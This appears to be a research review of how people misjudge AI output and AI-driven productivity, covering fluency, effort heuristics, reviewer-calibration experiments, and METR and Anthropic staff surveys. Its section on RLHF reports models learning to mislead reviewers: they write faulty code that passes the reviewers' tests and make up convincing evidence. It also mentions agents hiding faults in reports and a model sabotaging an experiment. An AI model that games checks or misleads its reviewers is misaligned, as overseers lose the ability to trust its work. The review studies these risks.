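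The effect was tiny, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Colleen Parks and Jeffrey Toth found an effect of 0.12 in 2006. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and a meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found a much larger effect for repetition, 0.49. So a reviewer who has read the same claim in five AI-written summaries is probably at more risk of being misled than one who has read it once in a clear typeface.

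In an influential 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that ease has similar effects whether it comes from the typeface, the wording or how readily something comes to mind. People tend to find what is easy to process more likeable and more believable, and to be more confident about it. A newer review by Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), *Metacognitive experiences as information*, adds clear audio and a familiar accent to these sources of ease. In one study it cites, by Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz, people thought less of a researcher's work when they heard about it through poor-quality audio.

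The related claim that difficulty makes people more careful has held up poorly. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Ninety percent of those who read the puzzles in a clear font got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint font. Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 later attempts to replicate it, covering more than 7,000 people, and found that the font made no difference. In a 2018 meta-analysis of studies on learning, Heping Xie and colleagues found that hard-to-read text did not help people remember more, though it made them expect to remember less. Difficulty can therefore lower people's confidence without improving their thinking, so there is little reason to expect researchers to catch more errors in AI output if it is harder to read.

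How easy an argument is to follow can be useful evidence of whether it is sound. Suppose half of the arguments a researcher reads are sound, and 80% of the sound ones are easy to follow, compared with 40% of the unsound ones. Two-thirds of the easy arguments are then sound. Now suppose a language model writes all the arguments and makes 95% of both kinds easy to follow. If half of the arguments are still sound, only half of the easy ones are, and a researcher who keeps relying on ease will be overconfident.

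People can learn to change how they interpret ease. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to associate easily processed statements with falsehood, and found this harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast. But such learning requires feedback about which statements were false, and a researcher may never get that feedback on an AI-written argument about future systems.

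Fluency may also distort forecasts of time. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *If It's Hard to Read, It's Hard to Do*, gave students instructions for an exercise routine in an easy or a difficult font. The fonts scored 6.3 and 4.3 on a scale where 7 meant very easy to read. Students who read the easy version expected the routine to take about 8 minutes, while those who read the difficult one expected about 15. The size of the effect is somewhat doubtful, given the small samples and the failures with the puzzle font. If the effect is real, a neat AI-written plan for an experiment would seem both quicker to carry out and more likely to be right.

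A proper test would give people the same AI answers, some correct and some wrong, in versions that differ only in how easy they are to read. Experiments in which longer AI explanations raised people's confidence come fairly close, but changing an explanation's length affects more than how easy it is to read.

### Effort as a sign of quality

People might also think less of AI work if it seems easy. Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people use an effort heuristic, judging the quality of a thing by how much work seems to have gone into it. In their first experiment, participants rated a poem higher when told it had taken the poet 18 hours rather than 4. In a second, participants tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken 26 hours rather than 4, and self-described art experts were no less susceptible. A third experiment used pictures of medieval armour,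 and the supposed hours of work mattered more when the picture was blurred.

According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the result with paintings but not the one with the poem. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it with new participants, with mixed results. People also differ in what they infer from effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008), participants exposed to the idea that good art takes effort drew different conclusions from the time an artist had spent than those exposed to the idea that it takes talent.

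Unlike most of the other explanations, this one has been tested with AI several times. Magni, Park and Chao (2023), in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, ran four experiments in which people rated the same works under different labels. People rated Aboriginal-style paintings lower when they believed AI had made them, at 3.43 rather than 3.65 out of 5 in one experiment and 3.84 rather than 4.27 in another. The label made no difference to ratings of advertising posters or business ideas, although people thought AI had put less effort into both.

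Magni and colleagues conclude that lower perceived effort drives the lower ratings. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants rated the posters before they rated the effort and may have credited more effort to posters they liked. The final experiment tested this better by also varying how long each painting had supposedly taken. A longer stated time raised the creativity rating by 0.10 points, compared with 0.43 for a human label. Effort therefore matters, but most of the penalty for AI paintings seems to come from something else.

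A perceived lack of authenticity may be why people rate AI-labelled stories lower. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which authenticity explained the lower ratings better than effort or emotional depth did. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan for its article *Lit bots beware* that presenting the story as a collaboration between a person and AI did not reliably reduce the penalty. However, *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion* (Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad, 2025) includes both perceived effort and perceived creativity in its explanation.

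Evidence from outside the arts is less consistent. Brookings, in *When people think AI did the creative work, task meaning and effort decline*, reports that people found identical health-campaign slogans less creative and less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, found that people who thought AI had written the content had a lower opinion of its creator but did not judge the content itself differently. Rae's materials, which included news, travel and health content as well as jokes, were closer to factual writing.

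None of these experiments tested whether people could spot an error. Their participants also judged work done by other people or machines, whereas alignment researchers who use AI put in some of the effort themselves. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, people who had worked harder on an advertising slogan rated it 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 for those who had worked less. Independent judges' ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly. The result is tentative, with only 35 slogans, but it suggests that a researcher could undervalue a script that AI wrote in a minute and overvalue one that took an afternoon of prompting.

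An AI system can also seem to be working harder when it takes longer to answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay was artificial and did not affect the quality of the answers. People rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7 with a two-second delay, 6.09 with nine seconds and 6.11 with 20. They also found the nine-second answers slightly more useful than the two-second ones. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

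The delay did not affect how much people trusted the information, how hard they felt they had worked or how many prompts they wrote. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings of the answers, and the result for usefulness would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Still, the experiment shows how the effort heuristic, which can lead people to discount AI work, could also lead them to credit it. For example, an agent that has run overnight and returned a long log may look diligent regardless of what it did.

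Researchers need not rely on effort to judge work that has a clear test of success. Kruger's experiment with blurred images of armour suggests that people rely on effort most when quality is hard to see. If so, researchers are more likely to misjudge work on what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, such as interpreting an experiment, than code with good tests.

### Believing that one understands

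A researcher can also accept a faulty argument because they think they have followed it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for the plots of films and for procedures such as baking biscuits, so general overconfidence does not explain it. People seem to think they know how a device works when they only know roughly what it does, or could work out the mechanism only with the device in front of them.

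The first of their studies had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but the drop in ratings has since appeared in other settings. The evidence for its wider effects is weaker. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that explaining how a policy would work made people's political views less extreme. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, people again lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but their views did not become more moderate.

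Outside help can make the illusion worse. In a 2015 paper, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched the internet for explanations rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects. The participants seem to have confused what they could look up with what they knew. An AI assistant answers more directly than a search engine, so it could have a stronger effect.

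Michael Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with AI in 2021, though with an older kind of system. Their participants, 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, had no technical training. They saw how much each input had raised or lowered a model's individual predictions. They formed an impression of how the whole model worked, but felt they understood it less after the researchers examined them on it. Alignment researchers know far more about models than these participants, but they also try to infer a model's general behaviour from explanations of particular cases.

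The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) extended the idea to science as a whole in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill: searching and summarising the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing data, and judging the merit of research. They warn that relying on AI in these roles could produce three illusions:

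- Scientists may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do, because the AI's explanation seems to be their own.
- They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help them test.
- They may believe that AI is objective, when its data and design reflect particular points of view.

The second illusion has a clear counterpart in safety testing. A team whose agents run thousands of behavioural tests could believe it has covered all the ways a model might misbehave, when it has covered only those that agents are good at testing for.

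Messeri and Crockett's paper argues from earlier psychology and from what scientists have written about AI. It contains no experiment showing that scientists who use AI have these illusions. An editorial in *Nature*, which published the paper, endorsed the warning. Some later evidence supports the part about neglected hypotheses. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41 million papers and found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than research without it. Their finding does not show that the scientists believed they were covering everything.

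The philosopher Eamon Duede had already replied to worries of this sort in 2023, arguing that scientists often use AI to find promising ideas and then establish them by other means. If a model suggests a molecule and a laboratory confirms that it kills bacteria, nobody needs to understand how the model chose it. His argument is persuasive where such confirmation exists, but much less reassuring for conceptual alignment research, where confirmation doesn't come in time and a researcher's sense of having understood an argument may be most of the evidence.

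### Which causes could produce both errors

The table shows what each explanation implies if AI makes work feel easier. A dash means that the explanation has no direct bearing.

| Explanation | Time spent with AI should seem | AI output should seem |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | shorter beforehand, if plans leave out AI's failures | – |
| Faulty memory of durations | shorter for long tasks, but also without AI | – |
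| Lower mental load, person expects to judge the time | longer | – |
| Lower mental load, question comes as a surprise | shorter | – |
| Processing fluency | shorter beforehand | more likely to be true |
| Effort heuristic | – | worse |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | – | better understood |

The developers in METR's trial may have misjudged their speed because the work felt smooth. The same feeling could make a wrong answer seem right, so their error might be evidence that they would also accept faulty code. It would not be evidence of this if they misjudged their speed because they planned badly or misremembered their hours. If a shared cause such as fluency produces both errors, the people who most overestimate how much time AI saves should also accept the most wrong outputs, at least among people of similar skill doing similar tasks. Testing this would require measuring both errors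 in the same people, which none of these experiments did.

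## Experiments on spotting wrong AI answers

METR's first trial showed that developers misjudged their speed, but it didn't measure whether they were right to accept or reject each piece of AI code. Other researchers have scored such decisions by using questions with known answers and recording which AI answers people believed. Most of these experiments used models that are now obsolete, and few recruited experts.

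### How to score a reviewer

Calibration error measures how far a reviewer's confidence lies from the truth. To compute it, researchers sort the judgements into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were correct, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of judgements in the group × size of the gap)

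Ana gave each of the ten scripts a 60% chance of being correct, and six were correct, so her calibration error is zero. Ben gave 95% to the six correct scripts, a gap of 5 points, and 85% to the four faulty ones, a gap of 85 points. His calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 85 = 37 points.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben scores a perfect 1.

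Some of these scores can improve without any change in the reviewer. Suppose a third reviewer, Carla, accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. She gives 90% confidence to answers she accepts and 50% to those she rejects. She reviews 100 answers from an older AI, then 100 from a newer one.

| | Older AI, 50 answers correct | Newer AI, 90 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 40 | 72 |
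| Correct answers rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Carla's decisions that are right | 60% | 76% |
| Calibration error | 28 points | 9 points |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-acceptance rate | 60% | 60% |

With the newer AI, Carla makes more correct decisions and her calibration error falls by two-thirds. But she still accepts six in ten of the wrong answers she sees, and her results improve because she sees fewer of them. A laboratory that tracked only her accuracy would wrongly conclude that she had become a better reviewer.

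### Explanations and confidence

People who know little about a subject are only slightly better than chance at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 members of the American public 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For comparison, they extracted the probability that the model had internally assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

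In the first experiment, those internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' AUCs were about 0.59 to 0.60, the same as Carla's. The models' explanations evidently did not convey much of the information in the internal probabilities.

Participants were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone whose level of trust was appropriate for a more reliable AI would look overconfident on these questions.

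A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some answers had no explanation. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). They responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", which lowered their confidence. But such phrases help only if models use them at the right times, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are, like people, overconfident on average.

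Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reading this reasoning helps people spot wrong answers. Each of 125 high-school graduates judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

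| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This is more favorable to showing reasoning than the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain any of the differences in the last column. The notable result is that every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

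Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers in those cases and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Participants who knew the subject did better. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they knew the solution at once judged 80% correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem.

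### Higher scores, same overconfidence

Researchers usually have to judge work they have done with AI themselves, which differs from checking someone else's answer. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 452 people solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test. About half used GPT-4o. The researchers promised everyone a bonus for estimating their own score accurately.

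| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

AI raised people's scores by more than a third but did not help them judge how well they had done. The headline of Aalto University's article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is overstated, since people overestimated just as much without AI. An earlier experiment by Fernandes and colleagues did find more overconfidence among AI users, but its comparison group came from another team's study.

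People with and without AI overestimated their performance by about the same amount, but AI users underestimated their mistakes by a larger proportion. AI users made 6.7 mistakes on average and thought they had made 2.9, or 43% of the true number. People without AI made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4, or 62%.

The 246 participants in the earlier experiment, all of whom used AI, also estimated how many problems they would have solved without it. They believed AI had raised their score from 11.6 to 16.5, a gain of 4.9 problems. They actually solved 13.0, and people in the other team's study solved about 9.5 without AI, which suggests a real gain of about 3.5. Like METR's developers, they overestimated how much AI had helped, although here it did help.

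Much of the error seems to have come from overrating the AI. Participants thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, but it solved 13.7. According to Aalto University, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2). This correlation is weak and based on self-ratings, but it gives no support to the idea that AI researchers would avoid this mistake.

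### Models that learn to pass inspection

A reviewer's false-acceptance rate also depends on how the model was trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters consistently miss certain mistakes, this training can reward outputs that contain them.

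In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on two small models. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Pay depended on accuracy.

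The training hardly made the outputs more correct, but it made the wrong ones much more convincing. The false-acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and from 47% to 70% in another where the training signal came from ordinary chatbot users' preferences. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%, even though reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

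The weak point was the reviewers' tests. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. After training, the model often wrote faulty programs that also passed the reviewers' own tests, which were not used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

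These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. According to Wen and colleagues, this led reviewers to rely on their tests instead of working through the logic, which made them easier to mislead. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

Two features of the experiment probably made the false-acceptance rates higher than they would be in a laboratory. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long to read carefully in three minutes, and Wen and colleagues deliberately designed the programming reward to imitate a weak check. When they trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. Fuzzy tasks in alignment research offer no such measure of correctness, so an agent trained on how much researchers like its reports could learn to write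 reports that hide their faults in the same way.

### Insecure code and confident programmers

Programmers who write code with AI have more chances to notice a fault than people who review a finished program under a time limit, but they don't always take them. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analysed five short programming tasks in which security mattered, such as encrypting a message or adding a record to a database. Of the 47 participants, mostly students, 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 did not. Everyone could search the internet.

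On four of the five tasks, the AI users were less likely to write secure code. In the database task, 36% of them wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into ordinary input, compared with 7% of those without AI. Yet on every task, the AI users on average rated their answers as more secure than those without AI rated theirs.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The effect of AI on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) when all tasks were combined and participants' experience was taken into account. Perry and colleagues also report that people with insecure answers trusted the AI more. In the message-signing task, trust ratings averaged 3.5 among people with insecure answers and 1.0 among those with secure ones. But only one AI user (3%) solved that task securely, so the 1.0 is a single person's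 rating.

Codex is long out of date, and most of the newer evidence is about the code itself. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks and newer models did no better. That figure doesn't measure how many of the flaws a programmer would have caught. The same paper cites Ji and colleagues, who found that developers skip critical review and rate AI code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary.

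Developers describe themselves as more sceptical than this. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites, 46% said they distrusted AI output and 33% said they trusted it. But 84% used AI tools or planned to, and people who say they distrust a tool can still paste in its code when they're busy.

### When experts do the checking

Most people in these experiments knew little about what they were judging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on 27 radiologists, who did know their subject. They classified 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the experimenters had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

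When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The test was unusually harsh, because the AI was right the first ten times and then wrong almost a third of the time. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that expertise alone solves the problem.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar pattern among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic task. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. If alignment researchers do the same, they will defer most on hard-to-supervise tasks, where their own judgement is weakest.

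Evidence on scientists using recent models is more anecdotal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed how well models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 reviewed papers in Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened a paper's code and found problems there, and one thought a human reviewer would not have done so. The experts sometimes checked the AI's criticisms only partially. One judged a criticism correct but admitted not having read all of the code. Another wrote, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code", and one of the criticisms checked this way came from Claude itself. Checking a model's work with a closely related model may not reveal the first model's blind spots.

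### Learning whom to trust

A researcher who works with the same AI for months might learn when to doubt it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people learn to doubt an AI depends on whether they find out the right answers. Their participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. An AI adviser was right on either all, half or none of the first four.

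When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, advisers who had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers who had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the good advisers were no more persuasive than the bad ones, and possibly less.

Feedback did not always work so well. In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Some of them watched it get four questions in a row wrong, and 61% of those still adopted its answer to the fifth. Jones and colleagues had chosen a fifth question that each student was unsure about, so some would have switched anyway (the researchers put the chance rate at about 40%). On that question, GPT-4.5 persuaded students 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was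 true. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that GPT-4.5 was more convincing when it was right.

The students were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. The always-wrong adviser had been instructed to mislead them, but they rated it 5.7 out of 7 for making honest mistakes and 5.9 for misleading them on instruction. Alignment researchers need to make the same distinction when a model does bad work, because a model that is sabotaging an experiment calls for a very different response from one that lacks the ability to run it.

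A researcher knows immediately when code crashes, but may get no sign of a mistake when code runs and computes the wrong thing. A mistaken argument about future models can go unnoticed in much the same way.

### Rejecting correct answers

People reject good AI answers as well as accept bad ones. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rejected 25% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on what they saw alongside the answers. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students stuck with a wrong answer to the last question 24% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. When participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

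Trials with doctors suggest that skilled people may make poor use of good advice too. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In the same team's 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

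Doctors overruling correct answers would explain these results, but so might doctors asking the model poor questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI support may help doctors more when they also get training in AI, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

The problem seems to grow as AI improves. Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that adding AI improves results when people are better than the AI at the task, but that such teams do worse on average as the AI becomes more powerful. Carla's case shows one way this could happen. With the older AI, she makes 60 right decisions out of 100, ten more than if she had accepted every answer. With the newer AI, she makes 76, which is 14 fewer than if she had accepted every answer. Her judgement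 is the same, but many more of the AI's answers are now correct, so she wrongly rejects more of them.

She may still be right to check. With the newer AI, she blocks four of the ten wrong answers but also rejects 18 correct ones, which is worth it if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much damage as rejecting a correct one. That is very likely true of evidence that a model is safe to release, but probably not of a chart in an internal presentation.

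### Experts, time and stakes

The table shows who the judges were in the main experiments, which AI they judged and roughly how long they spent. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Experiment | Who judged | AI | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | general public | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o | about a minute per question |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second experiment | general public | GPT-4o | under three minutes per problem |
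| Wen and colleagues | experienced readers, computing and engineering students | two small models | up to three minutes per answer, ten per program |
| Perry and colleagues | mostly students | Codex | 11 to 14 minutes for most tasks |
| Palod and colleagues | high-school graduates | DeepSeek R1 | under three minutes per problem |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | undergraduates | GPT-4.5 | about a minute per conversation |
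| Dratsch and colleagues | radiologists | simulated | – |

Only the radiologists were experts in what they were judging, and the advice they saw did not come from a real AI. No patient, job or model release depended on any participant's answers. Alignment researchers know far more about their subject than most of these participants knew about theirs. They can also spend days on a result, rerun it or ask a colleague. They should therefore accept fewer wrong answers than these participants did, at least for code and experiments, but these studies can't show how many fewer.

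Experimenters also need an answer key to score people's decisions, and hard-to-supervise tasks don't come with one. They can't use this method to measure how often researchers accept bad arguments about a future model until someone establishes which arguments are bad.

None of the experimenters in the table reported asking people how much time they thought AI had saved them. Fernandes and colleagues came closest to studying this alongside people's ability to spot wrong answers. In their second experiment, people using AI solved more problems than those without it, but they overestimated their scores. They also took about 52 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, though they had to prompt the model for every problem and fill in an extra questionnaire. If the researchers had also asked them how long the problems would have taken without AI, they could have checked whether the people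 who most overestimated their speed were also the worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

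## Surveys and output records from technical workplaces

Evidence from technical workplaces is newer than the experiments on spotting wrong AI answers, and it comes from people who use current models in their own jobs. Researchers can ask these people how much AI helps them, or count what they produce. But nearly everyone in these workplaces now uses AI, so researchers have no comparison group and must estimate what the same people would have done without it.

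### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. They averaged 12 years of programming experience, but only seven months of programming with AI agents.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on whether METR asked how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of them without AI their team would need to hire as a replacement, or what fraction of their value they would have produced without AI.

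Someone who would have needed two months to do the work without AI should also say they would have produced half of it in one month. METR wrote the questions so that these answers would match, but they differed noticeably. METR also expected the answers about copies to be the highest, because two people who have to coordinate seldom do twice the work of one. Those answers were not clearly higher. People's estimates therefore depend partly on how the question is worded, apart from whether they are accurate.

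METR's respondents gave median estimates of value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and a median forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the 1.25-fold speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed AI had given them, although it had slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so its respondents may well have been right. But they would have given the same answers if they had only felt more productive.

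The sample may also have favoured people with strong views on AI. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It discarded 10 of the 359 responses because they contained many contradictions or impossible answers. Only about a third of respondents gave no suspect answers, and the median for speed can change depending on how strictly METR filters the responses.

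METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth. They may instead have overcorrected, or have jobs that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, what people have read about AI changes how much they think it helps them. That would be a reason to doubt that the other respondents simply reported what they had observed at work.

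METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions:

- Two had published work that METR could examine, and METR is confident that both overstated their gain.
- Two described AI agents doing things that METR found hard to believe.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity more than value.
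- Two gave too little detail to judge.

METR could check two of the claims, and both were too high. But the people who give the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to have overestimated, so this is weak evidence about whether someone who answered 1.5 did too.

METR also tried to test the answers by asking what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month's access. That is consistent with a sizeable gain, but METR considers the evidence weak because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work, and because a language model estimated the respondents' salaries from their employer and location.

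Surveys like this come closer than any other workplace evidence to recording a person's felt speedup. They can show how large it is, how it varies between groups and whether someone's answers agree with each other, but not whether it is accurate, because nobody timed the same work without AI.

### How quick extra tasks inflate speed estimates

METR had expected speed estimates to exceed value estimates because of substitution, the economists' term for switching to tasks that have become cheap. One of METR's examples is an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose she spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, at her usual pace, and four hours on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 156 hours:

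speedup on the week's tasks = (36 + 30 × 4) ÷ 40 = 3.9

She can truthfully say that AI made her almost four times as fast, but she would not have spent 120 hours on a website without it. Her choices roughly limit what the website is worth to her. She now thinks it is worth spending four hours on, so its value should be at least four hours of her usual work, and it was evidently not worth 120. If it is worth eight, her week produced as much value as 44 ordinary hours, a gain of only 10%.

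She remembered correctly and accurately judged how hard the website would have been, so her answer about time is right. The mistake comes when someone treats that answer as a measure of how much more she achieves. This mistake can't explain the error in METR's first trial, because developers there listed their tasks before they knew which ones would allow AI.

The extra tasks can also be important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. If one of those experiments reveals a dangerous flaw in a model, it could be worth more than the rest of the month's work. A speed estimate measures it by the hours it would have taken by hand, as it does the website.

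METR was surprised that the gap between its speed and value figures was not larger. It suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys also count their new tasks, and so report more than the value they gain.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about whether its models are becoming dangerous. Its safety policy treats AI that can do or greatly speed up AI research as a risk, because models could then improve faster than people can make them safe. The company publishes its evidence in risk reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

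In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model was too capable for most of the company's tests to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as 16 who each put it at 45%.

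METR also thought that the survey's wording might have led people to give low answers. Anthropic stated in the introduction that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially chose a higher answer, but not those whose answers were reassuring, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

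METR rated the framing and the follow-ups as minor problems. It was more concerned that the staff might not know, and cited its own first trial as a reason to doubt people's judgement of how AI affects their work. It most doubted the staff's judgement of what a model could do with better tools when they had spent little time with that model. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research.

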